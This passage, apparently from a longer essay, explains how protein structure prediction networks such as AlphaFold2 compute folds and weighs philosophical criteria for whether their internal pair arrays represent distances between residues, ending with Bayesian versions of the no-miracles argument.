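# Whether internal states of protein structure prediction networks represent protein geometry

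## Protein geometry and the networks that predict it

Protein structure prediction networks are neural networks that compute the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its amino acids. The best known is AlphaFold2, which DeepMind entered in 2020 in CASP14, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms (Å) in that contest, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Later networks include Meta's ESMFold, DeepMind's AlphaFold3 and the open-source Boltz.

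To predict the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence, each of these networks computes large arrays of numbers, which researchers routinely describe as being about the protein. Jumper and colleagues, for instance, write that the elements of one array "encode information about the relation between the residues". Others describe a module of the network as working out which parts of the protein lie close together. Whether such descriptions are true is partly a philosophical question, about what it takes for a number inside a machine to represent a distance, and partly an experimental one. Both parts require some knowledge of protein geometry and of what the networks compute.

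### Residues, folds and distances

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. Every residue contributes the same few atoms to the chain's backbone: a nitrogen, a central carbon (written Cα) and a second carbon with an oxygen attached. A side chain attached to the Cα differs from one kind of residue to the next and gives each kind its size and charge.

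Hydrogen bonds between backbone atoms hold short stretches of the chain in a few regular shapes. In an alpha helix, the backbone coils like a spring, and each turn bonds to the next. In a beta strand, the backbone runs almost straight and bonds to neighboring strands. The simplest arrangement of strands is the beta hairpin, in which a short loop connects one strand to a second that runs back beside it. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann et al., 2026) illustrates it with the twelve residues SWTWENGKWTWK, written in one-letter code. The chain turns around in the middle, so the second residue faces the eleventh. They are nine places apart in the chain, but the typical spacing between Cα atoms on paired strands is only about 5.5 Å. Hairpins are common in experiments on these networks because they are about the smallest motif in which residues far apart in the sequence have to come together.

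The most direct way to describe a whole fold is to list its coordinates. For example, the CASP14 target ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, had 106 residues in the form used for the contest, so listing three coordinates for each Cα takes 318 numbers. These numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of origin and axes, so rotating the protein by 90 degrees changes nearly all of them, although the protein is the same.

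Distances do not have this defect. Suppose we rotate every position x by a rotation R and then shift it by a vector t. The new distance between residues i and j is

‖(Rxᵢ + t) − (Rxⱼ + t)‖ = ‖R(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Shifting or rotating a protein does not change the distances between its atoms, so a table of the distances between every two Cα atoms, called the distance matrix, describes the fold independently of viewpoint. ORF8 has 5,565 distinct pairs of residues, so its matrix holds far more numbers than the 318 coordinates of its Cα atoms. These distances constrain one another so heavily that most tables of 5,565 positive numbers fit no three-dimensional shape. The matrix cannot distinguish a fold from its mirror image, because both have exactly the same distances, but real proteins come in only one of the two forms.

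A coarser description keeps only the contacts, the pairs of residues closer than some cutoff. Lu and colleagues use 8 Å between Cα atoms; other researchers apply the same cutoff to Cβ atoms, the first carbon of each side chain. A contact map marks these pairs on a grid, where a helix appears as a thick band along the diagonal and a hairpin as a stripe at right angles to it. Torsion angles describe how far the chain twists about each successive bond. Like distances, they do not depend on viewpoint, but they also distinguish a fold from its mirror image, which distances cannot do. However, their errors add up, so a few degrees of error near the start of the chain can move everything after it out of place.

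### Why related sequences carry information about distance

Proteins with a common ancestor usually keep the same fold while their sequences diverge. Biologists line up such sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), with one row per sequence and one column per position. Bochtler (2024) explains in *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars … are changing structural biology* that the inside of a protein is tightly packed, so a change to one residue typically requires a compensating change in a neighbour. In Bochtler's example, every sequence with leucine at position 2 has alanine at position 5, and every sequence with alanine at position 2 has valine at position 5. Such a pattern across many sequences is evidence that the two positions touch.

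Correlated mutations are imperfect evidence of contact. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also tend to change together, even if they lie far apart. Before deep learning, researchers separated direct from indirect correlations with Potts models, statistical models that generalise a model of magnetism from physics. The first AlphaFold, in 2018, did this better with a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. It predicted a table of distances in ångströms, which anyone could compare with a solved structure, and a separate optimisation procedure then searched for a fold that matched them. AlphaFold2 instead has an array of learned numbers without units between its two halves, and it takes an argument to establish what those numbers represent, if anything.

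AlphaFold2 still depends on the alignment. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences at a typical position, while going beyond about 100 improves it little. They conjecture that the alignment is needed to find the rough fold but matters much less for refining it. The input therefore contains indirect information about distances, so a correlation between an internal value and a distance may partly come from the input.

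### Weights and activations

A neural network is a very long formula whose adjustable constants are called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. After training, the weights stay the same for every protein. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they differ from protein to protein.

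The distance between two residues, such as 6 Å between residues 20 and 60, is a fact about a particular protein, so only an activation, which varies with the protein, could represent it. A claim about a module's function instead concerns the operation its weights define, which is the same for every protein.

### One protein through AlphaFold2

For ORF8, AlphaFold2 receives the protein's sequence, an MSA that standard search tools have assembled from databases, and, where they exist, the known structures of a few related proteins, called templates. From these it builds two arrays. The MSA array holds 256 numbers for every residue in every aligned sequence. The pair array holds 128 numbers for every ordered pair of residues, which for ORF8 makes 106 × 106 × 128, or about 1.4 million numbers. Engineers call the pair array the "pair representation", but this name does not establish that it represents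 anything.

The pair array initially contains almost no geometric information. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026), a walkthrough with working code, shows that the initial 128 numbers for residues i and j are the sum of three learned vectors. One depends on the amino acid at i, one on the amino acid at j, and one on how many places apart the two are in the chain, with all separations beyond 32 treated alike. None of the three depends on the alignment.

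Both arrays then pass through the trunk, a stack of 48 blocks that Jumper and colleagues named the Evoformer. Several steps in each block use attention, which updates each entry of an array with a weighted average of other entries, where the weights depend on the entries' values. Each block performs the following steps in order.

1. Row attention works along each sequence of the MSA array. The weight that residue i gives to residue j is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + bᵢⱼ). Here qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors of length d computed from the MSA array, and bᵢⱼ is a number computed from the pair array. The pair array thereby affects which residues exchange information.
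2. Column attention works down each position of the alignment, across the different sequences.
3. A small two-layer network, the transition, transforms each entry of the MSA array separately.
4. The outer product mean carries information from the MSA array into the pair array.
5. Two triangle multiplicative updates change the numbers for the pair (i, j) using the numbers for pairs that join i and j to a third residue, for every possible third residue.
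6. Two rounds of triangle attention do something similar with attention weights.
7. A second transition transforms each entry of the pair array separately.

Each step adds its result to the array instead of overwriting it, so the numbers for a pair at block 30 are the sum of everything earlier steps contributed.

The fourth step is where covariation enters the pair array. For each sequence s, the network computes two short vectors, aₛᵢ from the MSA entry at position i and bₛⱼ from the entry at position j. It then multiplies every element of the one by every element of the other and averages over the N sequences:

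zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ + Linear( (1/N) Σₛ aₛᵢ ⊗ bₛⱼ )

where zᵢⱼ stands for the 128 numbers of the pair and "Linear" for a learned linear map. If the short vectors were plain labels for amino acids, the average would be a table of how often each combination of amino acids occurs at the two positions, which is the raw material of the older covariation methods. In fact the vectors are learned, and the step recurs in all 48 blocks, so what it passes on can change as the MSA array changes. The order of steps is not sacred. *Efficient AlphaFold2 Training using Parallel Evoformer and Branch Parallelism* (2022) describes a later variant that puts the outer product mean at the start of the block, which lets a computer process the two arrays in parallel. The 48 blocks share a design but no weights, as *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022) points out, so block 3 and block 40 may do quite different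 things.

After the last block, the structure module turns the arrays into coordinates. It takes the pair array and a single array of 384 numbers per residue, which comes from the MSA array's row for ORF8 itself. It represents each residue as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, and starts with all 106 at the origin in the same orientation. It then moves and rotates them in eight passes that share the same weights. In each pass, invariant point attention mixes information between residues, with attention weights that depend on the single array, the pair array and the current distances between residues. Moving or rotating the whole protein does not change the result. The pair array stays fixed throughout, and Jumper and colleagues describe its contribution to the attention as the primary way it controls the structure. Finally, the module predicts torsion angles, which determine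 the positions of the remaining atoms.

At this point, the trunk's pair array also goes to the distogram head, a single linear map that converts the 128 numbers for each pair into 64 scores, one per distance range. The ranges span 2 to 22 Å, and the last also includes everything farther away. The head averages the scores for (i, j) and (j, i), since a distance has no direction, and converts them into probabilities. These distances are between Cβ atoms (Cα for glycine, which has no Cβ), whereas many later experiments test for Cα distances. The two can differ by up to 3 Å, because the bond between Cα and Cβ is about 1.5 Å long. The structure module uses the pair array directly, not the distogram.

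The whole network then runs again, in a procedure called recycling. The arrays from the end of the first pass, together with the distances between the atoms it has just placed, feed into the arrays at the start of the second. With four passes through 48 blocks, one prediction of ORF8 produces 192 successive states of the pair array. To see what structure each state would yield, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each block, with the rest of the network frozen. For ORF8, the structure changed several times and needed nearly the full depth of the network to settle. For LmrP, a protein of 408 residues, the correct fold of each domain appeared within the first few layers. Recycling complicates any study of where geometry first appears, because the pair array receives distances by design from the second pass onward. Lu and colleagues switched recycling off for a similar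 reason, to keep cause and effect simple, and found that this made little difference for the short proteins they studied.

### What the training loss supervises

The loss is a weighted sum, and its terms fix which quantities the network has to get right. Hayduk's code, which follows the original supplement, gives these terms and weights for the main phase of training:

| Term | Quantity compared with the target | Source of the network's value | Weight |
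|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-aligned point error (FAPE) | Positions of all atoms | Structure module, last pass | 0.5 |
| Auxiliary | Backbone positions and torsion angles | Structure module, every pass | 0.5 |
| Distogram | Cβ distances, in 64 ranges | Last pair array | 0.3 |
| Masked MSA | Amino acids missing from the input alignment | Last MSA array | 2.0 |
| Confidence | Local accuracy of the prediction | Single array, after the structure module | 0.01 |

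The terms have different scales, so their weights do not indicate their relative importance. A later fine-tuning phase adds more terms, including penalties for impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms.

FAPE measures errors from each residue's own point of view. If Tᵢ is the position and orientation of residue i in the prediction, xⱼ the position of atom j, and asterisks mark the true structure, the error is

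‖Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ − Tᵢ*⁻¹xⱼ*‖

averaged over residues and atoms, usually with a cap at 10 Å. Rotating the whole prediction leaves it unchanged. A mirror image does raise it, and Jumper and colleagues call FAPE the main source of handedness in the network.

The distogram term is an ordinary classification loss:

L = −(1/N²) Σᵢⱼ Σ_b yᵢⱼ(b) log pᵢⱼ(b)

where N is now the number of residues, pᵢⱼ(b) is the probability that the head gives to range b, and yᵢⱼ(b) is 1 for the range that holds the true distance and 0 for the others. In the main phase it is the only term that acts on the last pair array directly; FAPE reaches that array through the structure module. And because the head is one linear map, the loss can fall only if a linear map can recover distances from the array. Anyone who later fits a linear model to that array and finds distances has found something that training asked for. No term says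 what the pair array should hold at block 10 or block 30.

Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on experimentally solved structures and used it to predict structures for 355,993 other sequences. They then trained the final network, drawing three quarters of the examples from those predictions. Most of the distances treated as true in the final training run were therefore predicted by an earlier AlphaFold network, though they kept only predictions in which that network had high confidence.

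### How the other networks differ

Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) reproduced AlphaFold2's architecture exactly in *OpenFold*, so that either program can run the other's weights, and then trained it from scratch to matching accuracy. ESMFold does not use an alignment. Instead, ESM-2, a large language model trained on single protein sequences, supplies an array with one vector per residue. A 48-block trunk updates this array alongside a pair array, and a structure module like AlphaFold2's then produces the coordinates. AlphaFold3 handles DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, and gives the alignment a smaller role. It replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. Most of its trunk is a stack of Pairformer layers. Each layer updates a sequence array by attention with a bias from the pair array,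 and updates the pair array by triangle operations (*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*, 2025). Boltz-1 follows the same plan, with a short MSA module before 48 Pairformer blocks. Lu and colleagues point out that the sequence array never updates the pair array in the Pairformer blocks, while in OpenFold and ESMFold it does so in every block. The size of the pair array has barely changed. The configuration that the AlQuraishi Laboratory (2026) published for OpenFold3, its version of AlphaFold3, still uses 128 numbers per pair, though it cuts the MSA array from 256 numbers per entry to 64.

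### TM-score and pLDDT

Experiments on these networks constantly report two scores. The TM-score compares two structures of the same protein, usually a prediction and an experimental structure, after placing one on top of the other as well as possible. If L is the number of residues and dᵢ the distance left between the two positions of residue i, the score is

TM = (1/L) Σᵢ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²), with d₀ = 1.24 ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

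where d₀ is in ångströms and grows with the length of the protein. For a protein of 106 residues d₀ is about 3.8 Å, so a residue 3.8 Å out of place contributes half of what a perfectly placed one does, and a residue 30 Å away contributes almost nothing. That is the advantage over a root-mean-square error, which, as Bochtler notes, a few bad regions can dominate. The score runs from 0 to 1, and above about 0.5 the two structures usually share the same overall fold.

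pLDDT needs no experimental structure, because it is the network's estimate of its own accuracy. The quantity it estimates, lDDT-Cα, uses distances and no superposition. For a given residue, it takes every other residue whose Cα truly lies within 15 Å and computes the fraction of those distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5 Å, then to within 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four fractions. AlphaFold2 estimates the result for each residue with a small network on the final single array, on a scale from 0 to 100. Users generally take a value above 90 as a sign of high accuracy and one above 70 as a sign that the backbone is about right.

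Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a chain's pLDDT and its actual lDDT-Cα across 10,795 protein chains solved after the training cutoff, so the estimate is useful but can be wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues found that OpenFold's pLDDT was too high early in training, then too low, before it settled close to the measured accuracy.

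## When an internal state counts as a representation

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an intermediate activation, so AlphaFold2's pair array is a representation by definition. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word for something that helps to explain behaviour. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) describes this usage as implying that the system would have failed at its task if it had not represented the property. For a folding network, the claim that a state represents the distance between residues 20 and 60 then implies that the network would have placed those residues less accurately without that representation. This claim could be false, so we need criteria for judging it.

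### Vehicles and contents

The vehicle of a representation is the thing that does the representing, here a network's internal state, and the content is what it represents. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers blur this distinction when they use "feature" both for a direction in a network's activations and for a curve in an image.

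What a network represents (the content) and which part of it does the representing (the vehicle) are separate questions, as the online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out. In AlphaFold2, the content might be that residues 20 and 60 are 6 Å apart. The vehicle might be one of the 128 numbers that the pair array holds for those residues, or a direction, which is a weighted sum of all 128. A probe that recovers distances from all 128 numbers together suggests what the content is but doesn't identify the vehicle.

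If one of the numbers for residues 20 and 60 is 0.7, we also can't interpret it without knowing which values go with which distances in other residue pairs and other proteins. Harding therefore takes the vehicle of representation to be the whole pattern of activations over many inputs.

### Functional and relational representation

An internal state represents something in the functional sense when a system uses the state as a stand-in for that thing to guide its behaviour, as a rat uses its memory of a maze to choose its turns. Scientists also use "representation" in a relational sense, for a model that stands for its target. A metal model of DNA represents DNA in this sense, although nothing inside the metal guides any behaviour.

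In *Structure Representation of Deep-Learning Models*, Galli (2023) argues that AlphaFold's predicted structures represent proteins in the relational sense because prediction and protein have approximately the same structure. Domains, chains and contacts in one correspond to those in the other. Galli calls this a "structural dynamic approximate isomorphism", an isomorphism being a one-to-one match of parts and relations. On this account, the prediction must also give researchers access to the protein through a relation they have established, and it represents the protein correctly if and only if it meets the accuracy standard of the CASP contest.

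A common objection to such accounts is that isomorphism is symmetric. If the prediction matches the protein, the protein matches the prediction, yet nobody thinks that a protein in a cell represents a computer file. Galli replies that researchers use predictions to learn about proteins, which gives the relation its direction. The reply is reasonable, but it makes representation depend partly on the users and not only on shared structure. The word "dynamic" describes an aim more than an achievement, since Galli grants that AlphaFold predicts a single state of a protein. And if a prediction represents a protein only when the two approximately match, then a badly wrong prediction does not represent the protein at all, so it cannot misrepresent it.

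Even if Galli is right, we can't conclude anything about the pair array. A program that looked up the answer in a table of every known structure would produce outputs that represent proteins just as well, but it would contain no estimate of any distance. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant similarly treats language models as scientific models and looks for their target. In contrast, researchers who say that the Evoformer represents distances are making a functional claim, that the network uses distances to arrive at a fold.

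### Information

Harding proposes information, use and misrepresentation as three criteria for functional representation. She intends them as building blocks that philosophers with different theories can share, not as a strict definition.

The information criterion uses a standard measure, mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h the activation, H(Z) the uncertainty about Z in bits, and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once h is known. If half the pairs in a sample are contacts, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the activations allow a well-calibrated guess with 90% confidence for every pair, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry about 0.53 bits of information. A probe gives a lower bound on this information, because its expected log loss in bits is never smaller than H(Z | h). A folding network therefore satisfies the criterion if a probe predicts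 distances in proteins outside the probe's training set better than the overall frequency of each distance does. The network fails if its activations are statistically independent of distance.

If carrying information about distances were enough to represent them, a folding network could hardly fail to qualify. AlphaFold2's pair array depends from the start on how far apart two residues are in the chain, and neighbours in the chain are always close in space. The criterion also cannot measure any progress the network makes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review, cites the theorem that processing can preserve or destroy information but cannot add any. The pair array after 48 blocks therefore holds no more information about distances than the network's input did, and by this criterion the alignment would already represent the fold.

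Information is also too common to explain much about representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, observes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed but does not represent the ink. Information cannot be false either, so it does not explain how a representation can be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it, so only the thermometer can be wrong.

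### Usable format

Baker and colleagues distinguish information that is merely present from information in a format that later steps can use. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain needs several more stages of processing to extract it. A sequence alignment similarly contains information about the distances between residues that takes further processing to extract.

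The usual test is whether a linear probe can recover distances from the pair array. If only a large nonlinear probe can recover them, the array fails, because that probe may be computing the distances itself. The linear restriction is a stand-in for what the network's own later steps can do. It is exactly right for the distogram head, which is a linear map. But the triangle multiplicative updates multiply entries of the pair array together, so they could use formats that a linear probe would miss.

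Researchers disagree about whether a state counts as a representation if the system could use it but doesn't. Baker and colleagues identify three existing notions of representation, which require that a state carry information, that it be usable, or that the system actually use it, and they don't rank the three. Many neuroscientists accept usability, and say that a brain area represents a category if a linear decoder can recover the category from recordings. Finding usable states shows how a system could work. Requiring only usability also covers states that matter only later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone learned before knowing what it means. Philosophers more often require actual use, because a state that affects nothing cannot explain what the system does.

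Baker and colleagues asked visitors at a 2024 conference poster which notion of representation they had in mind and which one their publications relied on. Some relied on a looser notion in their publications than the one they had in mind, and none relied on a stricter one. The poll was informal, but it suggests caution with published claims, because the evidence may show that a network could use the information while the wording implies that it does.

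### Use

To test Harding's use criterion, an experimenter must reduce the information that the activations carry about the property, leave them otherwise unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse. A folding network satisfies the criterion if removing distance information from the pair array makes the predicted structures less accurate.

Erasing information about a property from the activations is difficult because nobody knows in advance how the later steps decode it. Harding takes every successful probe that is a plausible proxy for those steps, such as every small linear one, and requires the intervention to raise the uncertainty of all their predictions. Another difficulty is that the same activations carry information about several properties. Residues in a helix have characteristic distances, so an intervention that erases information about distance may also erase information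 about the helix, and the damage would not show which of the two mattered.

If damaging a state disrupts behaviour, that alone is weak evidence that the state is a representation. Baker and colleagues note that a stroke can disrupt a frog's hunting for reasons unrelated to any content about prey. Yetman's version of the criterion is stricter and requires behaviour to depend on the state in a way that fits its supposed content. If a state represents a distance of 6 Å between two residues, inserting it should place them about 6 Å apart in the predicted structure, not merely spoil the fold.

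Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether a state can represent something for only one task. Harding ties representation to a task, so a state could represent distance for predicting hairpins but not for predicting other folds. Yetman objects that a representation should explain behaviour across a range of tasks, as a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. On Yetman's view, a state that the network uses only for hairpins is a poor candidate for a representation of distance in general.

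### Misrepresentation

Harding's third criterion is that the state must be able to be wrong. Suppose two residues are 20 Å apart, but the pair array is in the state that normally goes with 6 Å, and the network places them 6 Å apart as a result. The state misrepresents the distance, which explains the error in the output. A network fails the criterion if its later steps never use any value as indicating a distance, because then no value leads to a mistaken placement.

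Yetman does not include this criterion. A map that is correct only about the highways still works for a driver who stays on them, and a good map used upside down leads its user astray. So correct representation does not by itself explain success, nor does misrepresentation by itself explain failure. Baker and colleagues call cases like the upside-down map misuse, meaning that the state is accurate but the system uses it badly.

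These arguments weaken the link between misrepresentation and failure, but they do not show that a state could represent something without being able to be wrong about it. The requirement that a representation can be wrong is also useful when applied to folding networks. If a state's content were simply whatever distance the network goes on to predict, the state could hardly be wrong, so anyone who says it is wrong must hold that its content concerns the real protein.

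### Structural correspondence

Some philosophers base representation more on shared structure than on correlation. On this view, a map represents a city because the relations between its marks mirror the relations between the places. According to Artiga (2024), the idea appeals because it is meant to answer sceptics who think cognitive science can do without representations, by identifying processes that are hard to explain without them.

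For a folding network's internal states to represent geometry, the states for all the residue pairs would together have to correspond to the distances among the residues. If A is 4 Å from B and B is 4 Å from C, then A and C are at most 8 Å apart. States that decode to 4, 4 and 20 Å for these pairs don't meet this condition, even if each state is decodable. The network must also use the correspondence. The triangle updates, which relate three residues at a time, at least make this possible.

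Correspondence alone does not determine what an internal state represents, because a perfect distance matrix corresponds equally well to a fold and to its mirror image. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity in how two networks organise their activations also does not determine what either network represents. They cite a mathematical result that chance correlations become more numerous as networks grow.

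### The disjunction problem

Suppose a direction in the pair array has a high value whenever two residues are in contact. It is also high for residues A and C, which both touch B but are 14 Å apart, because mutations at A and C are correlated. The state could represent contact and be wrong about A and C, or it could represent "in contact or joined by a shared neighbour" and be right about them. The state's values correlate better with the second property, which has no exceptions, but under that description the state is never wrong.

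The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the disjunction problem in 1987 against theories that let the causes of a state settle its content. Landau and Keren illustrate it with a horse that, in poor light, triggers the brain state that dogs normally trigger. If causes settle content, that state seems to represent "dog or horse" rather than "dog". They also describe a related difficulty, that causes come in chains. In a structure prediction network, a contact between residues affects which mutations persist, those mutations shape the alignment, and the alignment produces the activation. Correlation does not establish which of these earlier links the activation represents, or whether it instead represents the network's own prediction.

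### A function fixed by training or selection

According to teleosemantic theories, associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Evolution and development determine that function in animals, and training can determine it in a network. AlphaFold2's distogram loss rose whenever the last pair array gave a high probability of contact to a pair like A and C. The state's function is therefore to track closeness, so its high value for A and C is an error.

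The reasoning is less secure for the middle of the network, which the loss does not supervise directly. A state there can get a function only through what later blocks do with it. Harding notes that teleosemantic theories differ here, with Karen Neander emphasising the mechanism that produces a state and Millikan the mechanism that consumes it. This difference affects the verdict on A and C. If the early blocks correctly register a correlation in the alignment, a follower of Neander could say that the state is accurate and the alignment misleading. A follower of Millikan could reply that the state is wrong, because later blocks treat it as a sign that A and C are close.

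One objection to theories that base content on history is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. The copy behaves like a person, but on these theories its states would have no content because it lacks the history. Similarly, a network whose randomly generated weights happened to match AlphaFold2's would predict the same structures, and it seems odd to deny that its states have the same contents as AlphaFold2's.

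The philosopher Nicholas Shea has a more relaxed version of the theory. He holds that a representation stands in an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation or a correspondence, and takes part in internal processes that serve a task. Either evolution or learning can establish the task. Shea accepts that Swampman begins without settled content, but thinks it acquires some as it learns from success and failure. A folding network meets these conditions if the correlation between a state and a distance helps explain why training arrived at accurate structures, but not if the correlation is a by-product that contributed nothing to accuracy. Because most of AlphaFold2's training targets were predictions, even an explicit training loss does not settle whether the state's function is to track real distances or predicted ones.

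### Causal role in an abstract model

Another approach derives content from the part that a state plays in an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the network L with a simpler causal model H. The model fits if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the model:

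τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the simple model, and τ maps activations to the simple model's variables.

For a folding network, H might have a variable for the distance between each pair of residues, computed from the alignment, and a final step that places the residues to match those distances. An experimenter could take the network's state for a pair 6 Å apart in one protein and use it to replace the state for a pair 20 Å apart in another. The state has the causal role of a distance, and so represents distance, if the network's output changes as H predicts over many such swaps, but not if the output changes in some other way or stays the same.

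Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where each pair's relation is either "same" or "different". The obvious algorithm judges each pair and then compares the two judgements. The network's activations matched this algorithm only after the researchers rotated the activation space, so single neurons did not carry the representations.

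Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues: if any translation is allowed, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. AlphaFold2 would then implement both an algorithm that uses distances and one that doesn't. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal notion of implementation, but deny that every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network does on new inputs. For example, a translation fitted to hairpins should also predict the effects of swaps in helical proteins, and a contrived translation is unlikely to do so.

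Whether a network misrepresents something also depends on which model of its computation is chosen. No large network follows a simple model perfectly, and a more complicated model that reproduces the network's mistakes would fit it better. Under that model the mistakes are part of the algorithm, so nothing is misrepresented. Geiger and colleagues therefore conclude that attributing error to a network requires preferring a simpler, less accurate model, perhaps because it predicts better in other settings.

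### A number that nothing reads

Suppose that after training, one of the 128 numbers at block 30 closely follows the distance between the two residues, but every weight connecting it to a later step is zero.

A protein structure prediction network could contain a number that is proportional to a distance in the protein but unavailable to the rest of the network. This number satisfies the information criterion because a probe can recover the distance from it, and its format is about as readable as possible. Whether it is usable depends on the intended reader. An outside researcher could use it immediately, and the network could use it after further training. However, Baker and colleagues also count availability to the rest of the system as part of usability, so by their account the number is not fully usable.

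A number inside the network that tracks the distance between two residues fails the use criterion if setting it to zero leaves every predicted coordinate unchanged. It also fails Harding's criterion of misrepresentation, because a wrong value causes no error in later steps. Across all residue pairs in a protein, such numbers may correspond perfectly to the distance matrix, but the network does not exploit the correspondence. In a causal model where distances determine positions, changing the number should move the residues, but it does not.

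Whether the number has a function depends on its history. If the weights were always zero, training put no pressure on the number, and the correlation is a by-product. If an earlier version of the network used the number and later stopped, it might still have a function under a strictly historical theory, as a vestigial organ might.

So the number represents distance by criteria that require only that it be usable, but not by criteria that require it to be used. Yetman's conditions give no reason to count it as a representation, but they do not exclude it, since Yetman offers them as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

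AlphaFold2's distogram is a fairly similar real case. It has a function, since training rewarded its accuracy, and researchers treat it as representing distances between residues, but the structure module does not take it as input.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates Harding's criteria as experiments: training a probe, removing the information it detects, and patching that information from one input into another. The other criteria can also be matched with experiments.

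| Criterion | Experiment that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe for distance and test it on new proteins, against a baseline such as separation in the chain |
| Usable format | Limit the probe to operations that the network's next step could perform |
| Use | Ablate the distance information and measure the loss of accuracy; steer it and check that distances change as predicted |
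| Misrepresentation | Patch in the state of a pair at another distance and look for the matching error |
| Structural correspondence | Check whether the decoded distances fit one three-dimensional shape, and whether disturbing their relations alters the output |
| Function fixed by training | Retrain without a loss term, or follow the state through training, and see whether it still tracks distance |
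| Causal role in an abstract model | Swap states between proteins and compare the outputs with the simple model's predictions, including on unfamiliar folds |

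## Inferring internal representation from predictive success and from design

Most of the criteria above call for experiments on a network's activations, but some philosophers have looked for arguments that don't require examining the trained network. One is that AlphaFold2 predicts structures so accurately that it is hard to see how it could do so without representing proteins. Another is that its engineers built knowledge of protein geometry into the architecture, which may be a reason to expect geometry in the internal states.

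### The no miracles argument

Scientific realists think that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true. In 1975 Hilary Putnam sketched what became their best-known argument, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true.

This no miracles argument neglects base rates when applied to a single theory. Suppose that true theories succeed 90% of the time and false ones 10% of the time, but only ten theories in a thousand are true. About 9 true theories and 99 false ones will then succeed, so a successful theory has only about an 8% chance of being true. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that this objection assumes a random draw from the population of theories, which realists need not grant. Dawid and Hartmann instead repaired the argument by adding the frequency of success in a field,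 which can be observed.

In 2024 the philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel adapted the repaired argument to AI. Let S mean that a system used in science predicts successfully, A that it accurately represents what its task concerns, and F that a certain fraction of such systems has succeeded so far. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- P(S | A, F) is high: a system that represents its target accurately will probably succeed.
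- P(S | ¬A, F) is low: a system that does not will probably fail.
- Therefore P(A | S, F) is high: a successful system probably represents its target accurately.

Bayes' theorem connects the three:

P(A | S, F) = P(S | A, F) · P(A | F) / P(S | F)

The base rate P(A | F) is still unknown, but the premises constrain it. The overall rate of success is an average of the rates for systems that represent accurately and systems that do not, and solving that average for the base rate gives

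P(A | F) = [P(S | F) − P(S | ¬A, F)] / [P(S | A, F) − P(S | ¬A, F)]

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel illustrate this with a success rate of 0.9 for accurate theories, 0.1 for inaccurate ones and 0.3 overall. The base rate of accurate theories is then (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, and the probability that a successful theory is accurate is 0.9 × 0.25/0.3 = 0.75. The conclusion can therefore hold even in a field where most attempts fail.

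The result depends most on the figure of 0.1. If inaccurate theories succeeded 20% of the time instead of 10%, and the other two figures stayed the same, the result would fall from 0.75 to 0.43. At 30% it would fall to zero, since inaccurate theories would then account for all the observed success.

The overall success rate is also harder to estimate than the formula suggests. The calculation treats the system as a random draw from its field, which is the kind of assumption that Henderson rejects. But philosophers discuss AlphaFold2 because it won CASP14, and research groups seldom publish networks that failed. Sprenger (2016), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, adds that the argument's force varies with the discipline and with how stable its theories are. Structure prediction is not stable in this sense, since AlphaFold3 replaced much of AlphaFold2's design within a few years.

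Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel claim that the AI version of the argument is as good as the standard one, not that it is sound. A realist who trusts the standard argument should therefore accept the AI version, and an anti-realist who finds the AI version absurd can use it against the standard argument.

### From theories to networks

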